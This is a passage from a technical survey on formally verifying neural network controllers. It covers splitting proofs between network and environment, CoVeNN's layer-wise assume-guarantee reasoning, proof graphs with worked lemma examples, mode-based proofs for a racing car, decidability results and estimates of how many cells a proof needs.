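The experiments use the plane example, which Zhou and Tripakis call a 2D maze. They trained nine networks for the exact version and nine more for the noisy one. Each network has two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. All eighteen runs test the same candidate box, which extends from 0.55 to 0.95 in y. The undivided check gives Z3 the whole formula, with the one-hour limit. Times are in seconds.

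| Network | Exact: undivided | Exact: divided | Exact: cuts | Noisy: undivided | Noisy: divided | Noisy: cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 52 | 0.73 | 12 | 40 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2×40 | 114 | 0.70 | 13 | 297 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 2×48 | 410 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2×56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | 8 | over 3,600 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 2×64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 | 15 | over 3,600 | 0.61 | 12 |
| 2×128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 (refuted) | 64 | over 3,600 | 1.43 | 28 |
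| 2×256 | over 3,600 | 1.68 | 27 | over 3,600 | 1.18 | 23 |
| 2×512 | over 3,600 | 3.04 | 60 | over 3,600 | 2.30 | 45 |
| 2×1024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | 38 | over 3,600 | 5.23 | 102 |

The time for the undivided check rises steeply with network size, while the time for the divided check tracks the number of cuts much more closely than network size. In the exact maze, the largest network took less time than the network half as wide because it needed 38 cuts instead of 60. The number of cuts a network needs depends partly on its size, but also on how it behaves near the edges of the box and how tightly the verifier can bound it.

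The work per run is small. Each cut replaces one cell with four, so a successful run with k cuts computes output bounds for 4k + 1 cells. It makes 5k + 1 calls to Z3, one at step 4 for every cell and one at step 5 for every cell it cuts. The slowest run, with 102 cuts, needed 409 bound computations and 511 calls to Z3, and ended with a bridge of 307 cells. Each Z3 call involves only a box and the environment's short equations.

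The speed-up is probably too large to be explained by details of the set-up, although the baseline was a single solver with default settings on a CPU and AutoLiRPA ran on a GPU. The experiment shows that dividing the check is faster than giving Z3 the whole formula, but it doesn't compare the method with other ways of proving preservation.

The noisy maze is also a weak test of robustness to noise, because a network preserves the box there exactly when it preserves it without noise. With c between 0.5 and 1, the object ends up on the straight line between its current position and the place it would reach without noise. If both of those points are in the box, so is everything between them. The results show that the method accepts an environment with choices, but not how well it handles noise that pushes the object outwards, such as a gust of wind.

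The algorithm refuted the candidate only for the 2×128 network in the exact maze, where after 64 cuts it found a cell from which every step leaves the box. The controller may still be safe, because the object may never reach that cell and the safe region extends a little beyond the box. In the reachability runs by Zhou and Tripakis, both NNV and JuliaReach proved this network safe for 50 steps. A different invariant might prove it safe for all time, but nobody has supplied one. The remark in the paper's appendix that the tool verified safety in every scenario is therefore wrong for this network.

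### Limits, and later work on them

All of this evidence comes from one task with two state variables and very simple equations. Each added variable doubles the number of cells per cut, so the times are a poor guide to how long a system with ten would take. Someone also has to supply the candidate invariant, which here was a single box, chosen by hand and only slightly smaller than the safe region. In their talk on the method, Zhou and Tripakis distinguish discovering an invariant from checking one, and leave discovery for future work.

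Later research addresses some of these limits, mostly with different methods. An SMT solver may be unable to handle the environment half of the proof if the environment is complicated. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* keeps the separation but moves that half into an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. A tool called Vehicle passes the network's properties to a network verifier and makes the results available to the prover. The researchers used Vehicle to prove the safety of a continuous system for all time in the prover Rocq. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof in any interactive theorem prover. *Vancomycert* describes a related method, VerSAILLE, which starts from a finished safety proof about the environment and derives the condition that a network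 must meet.

Other researchers do not use an SMT solver. The whole-loop method of Li and colleagues needs no bridge when the verifier supports all the environment's operations. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) takes a similar approach to barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. It puts linear upper and lower bounds on the nonlinear parts of the condition, partly using Taylor expansions, which approximate a curve by its tangent and bound the error. The paper reports that its method outperforms SMT-based tools and works on much larger networks.

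Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, avoid the hand-picked box by training the controller and its invariant together. Their invariant is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and to certify it they only need to check a sign condition at a single point of a larger auxiliary system. They report examples with more than 50 state variables, far more than in the maze, but their problem is different because training can adapt the controller to the proof. Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm works with a fixed network, as anyone checking a controller trained by somebody else must do.

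### When the controller misreads the state

The maze networks read the object's exact position, but real sensors make errors. Suppose the network reads r instead of s, where each coordinate of r differs from that of s by at most ε. The network half becomes

Inv(s) ∧ |r − s| ≤ ε ∧ a = f(r) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)

where the middle condition applies to each coordinate. The environment half stays exactly as it was, because the object moves from where it is and not from where the sensor places it.

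Only step 3 of the algorithm changes. The verifier computes the output bound for the cell widened by ε on every side. If the true state is in the cell, the reading is in the widened cell, so the action satisfies the bound. Step 4 still uses the original cell and needs no new argument.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and x runs from 0.8625 to 0.95 in a cell. The verifier must cover readings from 0.8525 to 0.96, and the environment half still requires that a never be positive. Cutting the cell into thinner ones doesn't reduce the widening. An object at 0.95 can still give any reading from 0.94 to 0.96, and the controller must not push it to the right at any of them. Any proof must meet this requirement, since each of those readings can occur. Some of them lie outside the invariant, so the network must also avoid pushing right on inputs that correspond to positions the object never reaches.

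The treatment assumes that the error can take any value within its limits at each step, regardless of earlier errors. If the sensor instead has a constant bias, a finished proof remains valid, but an attempted proof may fail for a safe controller. Falsification also becomes less effective because Step 5 now needs every action in a wider bound to break the invariant. It can therefore miss failures that only certain readings cause, just as it misses those that only certain values of c cause. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles uncertain states with reachability analysis instead of an invariant.

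### Cutting the network itself

Even without the environment, the network half of the proof step still contains the whole network, which may be too large for a graphics processor's memory. The remedy is to divide the proof again, this time between the network's layers. The general technique, assume-guarantee reasoning, is decades old. In its simplest form, it means proving that one component has property P as long as an assumption A holds, and that another component guarantees A. A bridge predicate is such an assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for systems that combine networks with ordinary software, and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main difficulty.

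*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique inside a network with a tool called CoVeNN. The tool cuts the network into consecutive pieces and places a condition γ on the values that pass from one piece to the next. If the input condition guarantees γ after the first piece, and γ guarantees the output condition after the second, the whole network has the required property. With more pieces, the same argument uses a longer chain of conditions.

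Here γ can leave out the network's input because the later layers never read it again. A bridge over actions alone was not enough for the counter, since the environment reads the state again to compute the next one. If a network has skip connections, the cut has to include all the values that cross it.

In principle, then, the exact set of values that can occur at the cut always works as γ. CoVeNN uses boxes, which are easier to compute and may be too large. The tool therefore tries to shrink them, and an example by Duong and colleagues shows how, with two values at the cut:

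- The verifier proves that the values lie between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10. This box is correct but too large for the second piece.
- A search over sample inputs finds values only between −2 and 2 and between −4 and 4. This box is probably too small, since samples can miss the extremes.
- CoVeNN guesses a box in between, from −3 to 3 and from −5 to 5. The verifier cannot prove the guess, but its attempt does establish slightly weaker limits, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
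- CoVeNN adopts these proved limits, and they are tight enough to finish the proof for the second piece.

A wrong guess does not invalidate the proof, because the tool passes on only limits that the verifier has proved. For example, if the verifier tries to prove that a value is at least −3 but can only prove that it falls short by at most 1, the tool passes on "at least −4".

The test used seven image-processing networks with 20 properties each, and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Each property concerned whether small changes to an image could alter the network's output too much. The numbers of properties that each tool proved, out of 140, were:

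| Tool | Proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without shrinking the boxes | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

The largest network has 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN cut it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while both verifiers ran out of memory when used on their own. Shrinking the boxes made no difference for that network, but on one of the image-reconstruction networks it raised the number of properties proved from 3 to all 20.

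The claim of nearly seven times as many proofs depends on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools couldn't handle. On a family of smaller networks that fit into memory, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT proved exactly the same number of properties. The sevenfold gain therefore comes from getting around the memory limit, and someone whose network already fits shouldn't expect it. CoVeNN can report that a property holds or that the result is unknown, but never that the property is false.

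None of the seven networks is a controller, and none of these tests combined CoVeNN with the cell-splitting algorithm. Combining them looks straightforward in principle. For a cell at the edge of the maze, CoVeNN would have to prove that a is never positive there, and the environment half of the proof would stay the same. The maze controllers don't need CoVeNN, since the largest has only 2,048 neurons in two layers, but a controller that steers by camera images might. Its proof would also need a model of which images the camera can produce in each state, because the cells describe positions and the network takes pixels as input.

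## Drawing the lemma graph for a learned controller

A safety proof for a learned controller can use both a proof graph, which splits the proof by lemma and by kind of step, and a bridge predicate, which splits a single step between the network and the environment. Neither the proof-graph paper nor the bridge paper combines the two methods, so the construction below is built from their definitions and is not a published technique.

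Three narrow searches of the preprint literature found no proof graph with several lemmas for a neural controller, though one may exist under another name, such as a set of barrier certificates. The closest match was *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, which uses Vehicle and covers a wind controller and a medical controller. In work on protocols, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives each component its own contract and local invariant, and the conjunction of these invariants is inductive for the whole system. Its abstract doesn't mention neural networks.

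### Turning cells into action nodes

The designers of a protocol write its step relation as a list of alternatives. A learned controller's step relation has only one, in which the network outputs an action and the environment responds. Each lemma therefore has a single action node, whose formula contains the whole network.

The cells of a bridge supply the missing alternatives. Take a cell p and a bound ψ that a verifier has proved for the network's output on p. Together they describe a guarded action, which is the form that slicing requires:

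- The guard is that the state s lies in p and the number a satisfies ψ.
- The update gives each state variable the value that the environment computes from s and a.

Here a is a free parameter, and protocol actions have parameters too. In SimpleConsensus, the action that sends a vote has the sender and the receiver as parameters. Schultz and colleagues point out that such parameters can make a system non-deterministic even when its updates are deterministic. The noise factor c in the noisy maze can be another parameter.

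Number the cells p₁ to pₙ. The proof obligation for lemma L and cell pᵢ is then

Supp(L, i) ∧ L ∧ pᵢ ∧ ψᵢ ∧ Env ⇒ L′

where Supp(L, i) is the conjunction of the supporting lemmas. Zhou and Tripakis have one formula for each cell, with the entire invariant on the right. Here there is one for each lemma and cell, so there are more formulas, but a failure points to a particular lemma in a particular part of the state space. If the environment has cases of its own, such as an object that either moves freely or hits a wall, each case can have its own node as well.

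A valid graph proves safety because every real step from a state in the invariant is an instance of some cell's action. A counterexample at one of these nodes is inconclusive, as is a failed check in the bridge algorithm.

### A separate partition for each lemma

All the lemmas about a protocol share one list of actions, but whoever writes the proof defines the cells, so each lemma can have its own set of cells.

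A valid graph is still a proof after this change, because the argument deals with one lemma at a time. For any lemma L, the current state lies in some cell of L's partition, and the obligation at that node shows that L holds after the step.

The cells for L must cover every state that satisfies L and its supporting lemmas. If they leave out some of these states, the proof depends on other lemmas to exclude them, and the graph has no arrows to show this dependence. The cells may extend beyond these states, and because cells are boxes, they must do so if a lemma has a sloping boundary. The verifier then has to bound the network's output on some states that the proof doesn't need.

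Using a separate partition for each lemma can save a lot of work. If one lemma needs m cells and another needs n, separate partitions give m + n nodes. A common partition fine enough for both can have as many as mn cells, and therefore 2mn nodes, one per cell for each lemma.

The maze's invariant consists of four lemmas, a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Zhou and Tripakis's program keeps cutting a cell until all four limits hold after the step. A cell on the right-hand edge may violate only the upper limit on x, yet the program cuts it for all four lemmas. If each lemma had its own partition, only x ≤ 0.95 would need smaller cells there. Nobody has measured how much time this would save.

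### How the network spoils slicing, and how a contract restores it

An action whose update uses the network's output reads everything the network reads, which is normally the whole state. Any lemma about a variable that the controller directly influences then has the whole state as its slice, so slicing removes no variables at the nodes where the proof is difficult. Cells add to the problem because a box in the guard usually constrains every coordinate.

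A network contract gets round this. It is the bound on the network's output that a lemma needs on a given region. Call it C, and divide the node into two halves with a support set each:

- network half: Supp_N ∧ L ∧ a = f(s) ⇒ C
- environment half: Supp_E ∧ L ∧ C ∧ Env ⇒ L′

The environment half no longer contains f, and a is only a parameter. The slice for this half consists of the variables in L, the variables in C, and those the environment reads when it updates the variables in L. The projection argument for slices still applies, with a violation now defined as some action allowed by C breaking the lemma. The network half still involves every input, so slicing doesn't help there.

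Keeping two support sets also lets the graph show how each lemma is used. An arrow into the network half means the lemma limits the inputs on which the verifier must check the network. An arrow into the environment half means the lemma is needed to work out the system's next state.

The contract has to mention few variables for this to work. Suppose a controller brakes near an obstacle only when some signal y is negative, and braking is unnecessary otherwise. A contract that leaves out y would require braking regardless of y, and the network would violate it. So the contract has to mention y, which brings y back into the slice.

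### An example with three variables

The following example is made up for illustration and is small enough to check by hand. An object moves along a line with position x and speed v. The network also reads a fading signal y, which has no effect on the motion. At each step,

- x′ = max(0, x + 0.1v), so there is a wall at 0,
- v′ = a, so the network sets the next speed,
- y′ = 0.5y.

The action a is the network's output f(x, v, y), clamped to the range from −2 to 2. If u is the raw output, the clamped value is 2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(u + 2)), so the clamp can be part of the network given to the verifier. The object starts with x between 0 and 0.5, v = 0 and y between −1 and 1. The safety property S is x ≤ 1.

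S is not inductive by itself. From x = 1 and v = 1, the object moves to 1.1, and the network can do nothing about it, because its output affects the position only one step later. The proof therefore needs a lemma that limits the speed near the edge:

- L1: x + 0.1v ≤ 1
- L2: x ≥ 0
- L3: −2 ≤ v ≤ 2
- L4: −1 ≤ y ≤ 1

L1 supports S, because the next position is either 0 or x + 0.1v. To preserve L1 itself, the step must make x′ + 0.1v′ at most 1. Since v′ = a, this gives the contract

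a ≤ 10(1 − x′)

At x′ = 0.9 the output may be at most 1, and at x′ = 1 it must not be positive. The clamp already keeps a to at most 2, so the contract constrains the network only where x′ is greater than 0.8. A controller that always outputs 0 satisfies the contract wherever L1 holds, so the contract is satisfiable there.

The other lemmas bound the region on which the verifier checks the contract. S and L2 limit x, L3 limits v and L4 limits y, so together they form a box. L1 cuts off the corner where the object is close to the edge and moving quickly towards it. The sloping strip where x′ is between 0.8 and 1 takes up 15% of the box's volume.

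The complete list of obligations has twelve entries. Five are checks that S and the four lemmas hold at the start, all for the SMT solver. They are easy, because v = 0 makes x + 0.1v equal to x, which is at most 0.5. The other seven concern the step, with x′ short for max(0, x + 0.1v):

| Lemma | Environment half (SMT solver) | Network half (network verifier) |
|---|---|---|
| S | L1 ⇒ x′ ≤ 1 | none |
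| L1 | a ≤ 10(1 − x′) ∧ v′ = a ⇒ x′ + 0.1v′ ≤ 1 | S ∧ L1 ∧ L2 ∧ L3 ∧ L4 ∧ a = f(x, v, y) ⇒ a ≤ 10(1 − x′) |
| L2 | x′ ≥ 0 | none |
| L3 | −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 ∧ v′ = a ⇒ −2 ≤ v′ ≤ 2 | a = f(x, v, y) ⇒ −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 |
| L4 | L4 ∧ y′ = 0.5y ⇒ −1 ≤ y′ ≤ 1 | none |

Only the network half of L1 is hard to prove. The network half of L3 follows from the clamp for any network weights, and each of the five environment formulas takes one line of arithmetic.

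S is the root of the graph, and one arrow runs from L1 into its environment half. Arrows run from S, L2, L3 and L4 into the network half of L1, and no arrows run into L2, L3 or L4. S and L1 support each other, which creates a harmless cycle like those in Raft. The proof would still work without the arrow from S, but the verifier would have to check positions up to 1.2, which satisfy L1 if the object is moving back at full speed. The arrow from L2 is also optional because x is always greater than 0.6 within the strip, so L2 is useful only for a program that starts from the whole box.

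With the network in place, the slices of L1 and L3 contain all three variables, because v′ depends on f(x, v, y). With the contracts, the slice of L1's environment half contains x and v, and the slice of L3's environment half contains only v. The slices of S and L2 contain x and v, and the slice of L4 contains only y, with or without contracts. With the contracts, the signal y no longer appears in any environment formula except its own. L4 is still necessary, because without it the verifier would have to check the network for every possible value of y.

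The table gives L1 one node with a contract that varies with the state. The same proof with cells and constant bounds goes as follows. If the largest x′ in a cell is u, it is enough that a is at most 10(1 − u) throughout the cell. On the whole box u is 1, so the network would never be allowed a positive output. Cut the box at x = 0.5 and v = 0, which gives four cells:

- In the two cells with x up to 0.5, x′ is at most 0.7, and the clamp is enough.
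- In the other two cells, x′ can reach 1, so these need another cut.

Cutting each of those two cells into four at its midpoints gives ten cells. Four need only the clamp, and three allow outputs up to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively. The other three, where x is at least 0.75 and v is at least −1, still allow no positive output. Further cuts shrink this area but never remove it, as at the edge of the maze. A network whose output falls gradually and reaches 0 only on the line x′ = 1 therefore meets the contract but fails the check under every such partition.

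None of these cuts divides the range of y. The environment half of L1 doesn't contain y, so cutting that range cannot relax the lemma's requirement on the network. It can only help the verifier find a tighter bound. Slices can therefore show which dimensions are worth cutting, a use they don't have for protocols.

The contract with a varying bound avoids the problem at the line x′ = 1. Where x + 0.1v ≥ 0, the contract is equivalent to f(x, v, y) + 10x + v ≤ 10, so the verifier has to bound only one expression over the strip. For a system this small, α,β-CROWN could probably check the whole loop at once, without the graph. The graph becomes useful when there are dozens of lemmas, or when the environment is too complicated for the network verifier.

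### The earlier route: splitting by mode

Before either of these methods, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided the proof for a learned controller in another way, by the task the system is carrying out. Their system has a finite number of modes, such as driving straight or turning left. Each mode has a pre-region, where the system enters it, and a post-region, where the system leaves it. The proof needs four conditions:

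1. Every initial state lies in the pre-region of its mode.
2. Every state in a post-region triggers a change of mode.
3. From any state in a mode's pre-region, the system safely reaches the mode's post-region, and no change of mode happens earlier.
4. Every change of mode from a post-region leads into the pre-region of the next mode.

Together, these conditions imply that the system is always safe and never stops completing modes. Reachability analysis proves the third condition for one mode at a time, over a limited period. The induction is over modes rather than steps, so the approximation errors of reachability analysis reset at each mode change.

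The test case was a simulated racing car on the scale of the F1/10 competition. It steers ten times a second, has a top speed of 2.4 metres per second and senses the walls with 21 laser rays. The track can be any sequence of straights and 90- or 120-degree turns to either side. Other networks identify the current segment from the laser readings. Because these networks can be wrong, Ivanov and colleagues made the proof for each mode cover every controller the car might use by mistake.

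The car enters every segment through the same small region, only 8 cm across on a track 1.5 m wide, with its heading fixed to within about a third of a degree. To keep the approximation under control, Ivanov and colleagues slightly enlarged this region and divided it into 1,000 pieces for each turn:

| Turn | Average hours per piece | Of which on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 5.80 | 0.31 |
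| 90° left | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120° right | 12.22 | 0.58 |
| 120° left | 11.41 | 0.53 |

That comes to about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days if all 80 cores of their machine were busy throughout and each piece used one core. The networks account for only about 5% of it, so a faster network verifier would have made little difference here, unlike in the maze, where the network was the main obstacle. Much of the difficulty comes from the laser readings, because a ray may hit different walls from different positions in the same set, and the analysis has to follow each case separately. For the 90-degree right turn, a version of the car with smaller networks that reads its exact position needed less than two hours, compared with 5,800 for the laser version.

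Straight segments can have any length, so the proof for them needs its own induction. Ivanov and colleagues looked for a region that the car never leaves from one step to the next. A typical choice fails because a car near the right side of the region and pointing slightly to the right drifts out before the controller brings it back. They therefore proved that the car returns to a smaller region after some number of steps and stays within acceptable limits in the meantime. The three-variable example has the same problem, since S alone fails when the object is near the edge and moving towards it. L1 solves this by adding a condition on speed, whereas Ivanov and colleagues give the controller time to correct the error. A lemma like L1 for the car would have to relate its heading to its distance from the wall.

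A mode-by-mode proof also gives less detail when it fails. It identifies the type of segment and the part of the starting region, but the failed run covers many steps and every safety condition. The two methods could be combined by treating mode changes as ordinary actions in a proof graph, with lemmas that each apply in only one mode. Each mode would then need lemmas that hold from step to step, which may be harder to find than a pair of entry and exit regions.

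Later research has extended the idea of splitting by task, often with probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives each subtask a specification and proves that if every learned controller meets its own, some combination of them meets the specification for the whole task. Designers can then reuse a controller in a new task without retraining it. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) arranges the subtasks in a graph and tests the method on an agent that crosses nine rooms under random noise. For each subtask, it proves a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target without touching a wall. The arrows in that graph are routes through the rooms, not dependencies between claims as in a proof graph.

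Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) keep the guarantee absolute in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. They train a series of certificates for a spacecraft controller separately, then verify them jointly with ordinary network verifiers. Each certificate is a function that must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal, so it proves that the spacecraft will arrive as well as stay safe.

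In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed the racing car again with much less computation. They replaced the network that interprets the laser readings with a table of how often it produced each output on test data. Their model restricts the car to a grid and always gives the controller the correct segment type. Preparing the analysis took about six minutes. For a car likely to start in the middle of the track, facing forwards, the worst-case probability of crashing or exceeding the time limit was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns.

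Watson and colleagues also have a rule for tracks of unknown layout. It requires a condition on the probability distribution over the car's states that, if it holds before a segment of any type and the car does not fail, holds again afterward. If the probability of failure in any one segment is at most ε under this condition, the probability of failure over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, this bound is 63% after 100 segments, and it approaches 100% as k grows. The rule therefore cannot show that a car is safe for all time, whereas the proof by Ivanov and colleagues does show this for their model. Watson and colleagues defend using probabilities because, they argue, a contract gives no measure of safety when the network fails to meet it.

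## What changes when states are real numbers

Proof graphs suit protocols even though most protocol models, like models with real-valued states, have infinitely many states. A proof about leader election has to cover any number of servers. Counters such as Raft's terms can also grow without limit, so even two computers that pass a lock back and forth have infinitely many states if each transfer gets a new number.

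Protocols have more regular infinite state spaces, though, because they grow by adding copies of the same part. Their lemmas are mostly about whether two things are equal, which came first or whether a message exists. A learned controller has a fixed number of variables, but each can take a continuum of values, and the next state comes from arithmetic on those values. Methods for infinite protocols therefore carry over only in part.

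### Small instances, random search and symmetry

*I4* (Ma, Goel and colleagues, 2019) uses the observation that most protocols behave in much the same way at every size. In its lock server example, each server has one lock, which a client can take if it is free. For one server and two clients, a model checker automatically finds the missing lemmas: client 0 never holds the lock while the server has it, and neither does client 1. I4 replaces the named clients and server with "every client" and "every server", then passes the result to Ivy, which checks invariants for any number of nodes. If Ivy rejects a lemma, I4 drops it, and if the safety property itself fails, I4 starts again with a larger instance.

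This worked for seven protocols, taking from under a second to ten and a half minutes. Two-phase commit needed an instance with six nodes, and the others needed at most four of any kind of element. The model checker ran out of memory even on small instances of Paxos, a protocol for reaching agreement.

Results from a small instance of a protocol generalize better than results from a grid of sample points. Clients 0 and 1 follow the same program, so a fact about one is probably true of the other, whereas a network's output at x = 0.3 is weak evidence about its output at 0.35. An older method by Pnueli and colleagues proves that checking a protocol up to a certain size is enough to verify it at every size. But that size grows with the state of each process and becomes infinite if a process has infinitely many states, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a single real-valued variable rules the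 method out.

Guessing first and checking afterwards still works when states are real numbers. A bad guess by I4 does no harm, because Ivy checks the final invariant for all sizes. Similarly, an engineer can guess a lemma from a few simulations, as long as a sound tool then checks it on the whole continuous region.

Random search for counterexamples, which TLC performs on finite instances, also works with real numbers. Each trial draws a state that satisfies the assumed lemmas, runs the network, takes one step and tests the lemma. Finding no counterexample is only weak evidence that the lemma holds. If the bad states fill a box one tenth as wide as the region in each of six dimensions, they make up a millionth of its volume, and a million random samples miss them all with probability 37%. Lemmas that contain an equation are even harder to test this way, because random real numbers satisfy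 an equation with probability zero.

A counterexample also needs more checking than one in a protocol, because simulations of continuous motion involve rounding and approximation. The reachability tool CORA, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the specification, CORA recomputes it with reachability analysis to confirm the violation.

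I4 can generalize from "client 0" to "every client" because the clients are interchangeable in the protocol. Positions such as 0.3 and 0.7 are not interchangeable in this way. Some physical systems have a mirror symmetry, such as between left and right turns, but ordinary training does not make a network exactly symmetric. Ivanov and colleagues, for instance, verified their racing car's left and right turns separately.

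*Interactive Verification of Distributed Protocols Using Decidable Logic* (Shoham, 2018) explains another way Ivy uses symmetry. A user can generalize one counterexample into a lemma that excludes every state with the same pattern, such as two clients holding one lock, whatever the rest of the system is doing. With real numbers, a counterexample is a single point. In the three-variable example, excluding x = 1 and v = 1 leaves x = 0.999 and v = 1, which is just as bad. Someone has to choose a whole region to exclude, as in L1, which excludes every state where x + 0.1v > 1.

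### When a solver can always give an answer

Ivy restricts its users to a logic with relations and quantifiers ("for every client") but without theories such as arithmetic. A solver can always decide whether a proof obligation in this logic is valid, and any invalid one has a counterexample with finitely many nodes. Shoham reports that checking a 12-lemma invariant for Multi-Paxos, a version of Paxos for a series of decisions, took about 15 seconds.

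This logic is no use for a controller, because even x′ = x + 0.1v is arithmetic. But the proof obligations for a controller usually need no quantifiers beyond "for every state and step", and other results apply to them. The answer depends on which functions appear in the formula:

| Functions in the formula | Can an algorithm always decide one step? |
|---|---|
| ReLU network, linear environment | Yes |
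| ReLU network, polynomial environment | Yes |
| Exponentials, or sine on a bounded range | Unknown, but yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Sine on an unbounded range | No |

In the linear case, fixing whether each ReLU outputs 0 or passes its input on turns the check into a set of linear inequalities, which standard methods solve. The number of combinations is finite but doubles with every ReLU, and the problem is NP-complete. The three-variable example falls under this case if its network uses ReLUs, because the wall, max(0, x + 0.1v), is itself a ReLU.

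Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide formulas with polynomials. In the worst case, the standard general method takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables, so decidability is little help for a large network. It is still unknown whether an algorithm exists for formulas with exponentials, but a proof of Schanuel's conjecture in number theory would settle the question. Networks that use the smooth functions tanh or sigmoid instead of ReLU also fall under this case, even in a linear environment. Over an unbounded range, formulas with sine can encode questions about whole numbers that no algorithm can always answer, because sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π.

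Real benchmarks tend to fall in the harder rows. Of the twelve that Sasaki and colleagues describe, eight have a sine or cosine in the environment, and only one, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, combines ReLU networks with linear equations.

All these results concern one step and a given invariant. Deciding whether a loop is safe for all time is harder. No algorithm can do it for all loops, even when the controller is a ReLU network and the environment is linear, because such loops can simulate any computer program. Shoham notes a similar gap for protocols, where finding an invariant can be undecidable even though checking one is decidable.

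Solvers such as dReal handle the undecidable cases by allowing a small numerical tolerance δ. Given a formula that describes a violation, with every variable in a bounded range, such a solver always finishes with one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" is exact, so the step preserves the lemma. "δ-satisfiable" means only that a violation exists after each condition is loosened by δ, so it may be a false alarm. The tolerance can therefore prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. If a controller brings x + 0.1v to exactly 1, L1 holds but the solver raises a false alarm for every δ. If the controller never takes x + 0.1v above 0.9, a small enough δ gives a proof.

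### How many cells a proof needs

The gap between 0.9 and 1 in that example is the margin, the amount by which a lemma still holds after the worst step. The margin also determines how finely a tool has to divide the state space.

Write the lemma as g(s′) ≤ 0, where g is a function of the next state. For L1, g is x + 0.1v − 1. The lemma has margin m if g(s′) ≤ −m after every step from the region. Suppose that on a cell of width w, the tool's upper bound on g(s′) exceeds the true maximum by at most K·w. The constant K depends on how sharply the loop reacts to small changes in the state and on how loose the tool's bounds are. The computed bound is then at most −m + K·w, and this is no more than 0 if w ≤ m/K. A region with side D has room for DK/m such cells along each side, so in n dimensions the proof needs at most

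(DK/m)ⁿ cells.

With D = 1, K = 4 and m = 0.1, the grid has 40 cells along each side. That makes 1,600 cells for two variables and about 4.1 billion for six. Halving the margin doubles the number of cells along each side, which multiplies the total for six variables by 64.

A cell can have a different width in each variable. In the three-variable example, let the controller output a = 10(0.9 − x′), clamped to [−2, 2]. Then x′ + 0.1a never exceeds 0.9, so L1 has margin 0.1. With constant bounds on each cell, the tool's error is at most the range of x′ over the cell, which is the cell's width in x plus a tenth of its width in v. Widths of 0.05 in x and 0.5 in v make this bound equal to the margin, and 20 × 8 = 160 cells cover the box. The box doesn't need to be cut along y, because this output doesn't depend on y.

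Most of the 160 cells are finer than they have to be. Where x′ is at most 0.8, the clamp alone is enough. Adaptive splitting avoids much of this excess by cutting a cell only when its check fails. Suppose the margin is 0.1 plus the distance from one face of the unit cube. With cells as wide as the local margin allows, the estimated number of cells falls from 1,600 to about 145 for two variables, and from 4.1 billion to about 82 million for six. The count still grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, because the face with the smallest margin has n − 1 dimensions.

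Better bounds can help even more. If the tool approximates a smooth function by its tangent, the error shrinks with the square of the cell's width. With an error of at most 4w², the same margin needs only 40 cells for two variables and 64,000 for six. This is one reason to expect good results from methods that keep linear terms in their bounds, such as the linear bound propagation for neural barrier functions mentioned earlier.

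With zero margin, m/K is zero, so no cell width is small enough. This is why the algorithm could keep cutting forever at the edge of the maze even when the controller was safe. For a ReLU network in a linear environment, a tool can avoid the problem by computing exact bounds, splitting on whether each ReLU is active instead of cutting the state space into boxes. It then has finitely many exact linear pieces to check and finishes whatever the margin, provided that its arithmetic is also exact. Otherwise, the designer can change the controller to create a margin. In the three-variable example, a = 10(1 − x′) satisfies L1 with no margin, and lowering the output by 1 gives the controller that needs 160 cells.

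### Certificates for any number of vehicles

A column of fifty vehicles, each with a speed and a distance to the one ahead, has a hundred state variables, so dividing up the joint state space is infeasible. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead check each vehicle together with only those it reacts to. This is the closest counterpart to a protocol proof for any number of nodes, although they prove string stability, not safety. String stability means that when one vehicle brakes, the disturbance does not grow as it passes down the column.

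Each agent i, such as a vehicle or a drone, has a function Vᵢ that is zero in its resting state and positive elsewhere. After every step, Vᵢ may be at most

Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

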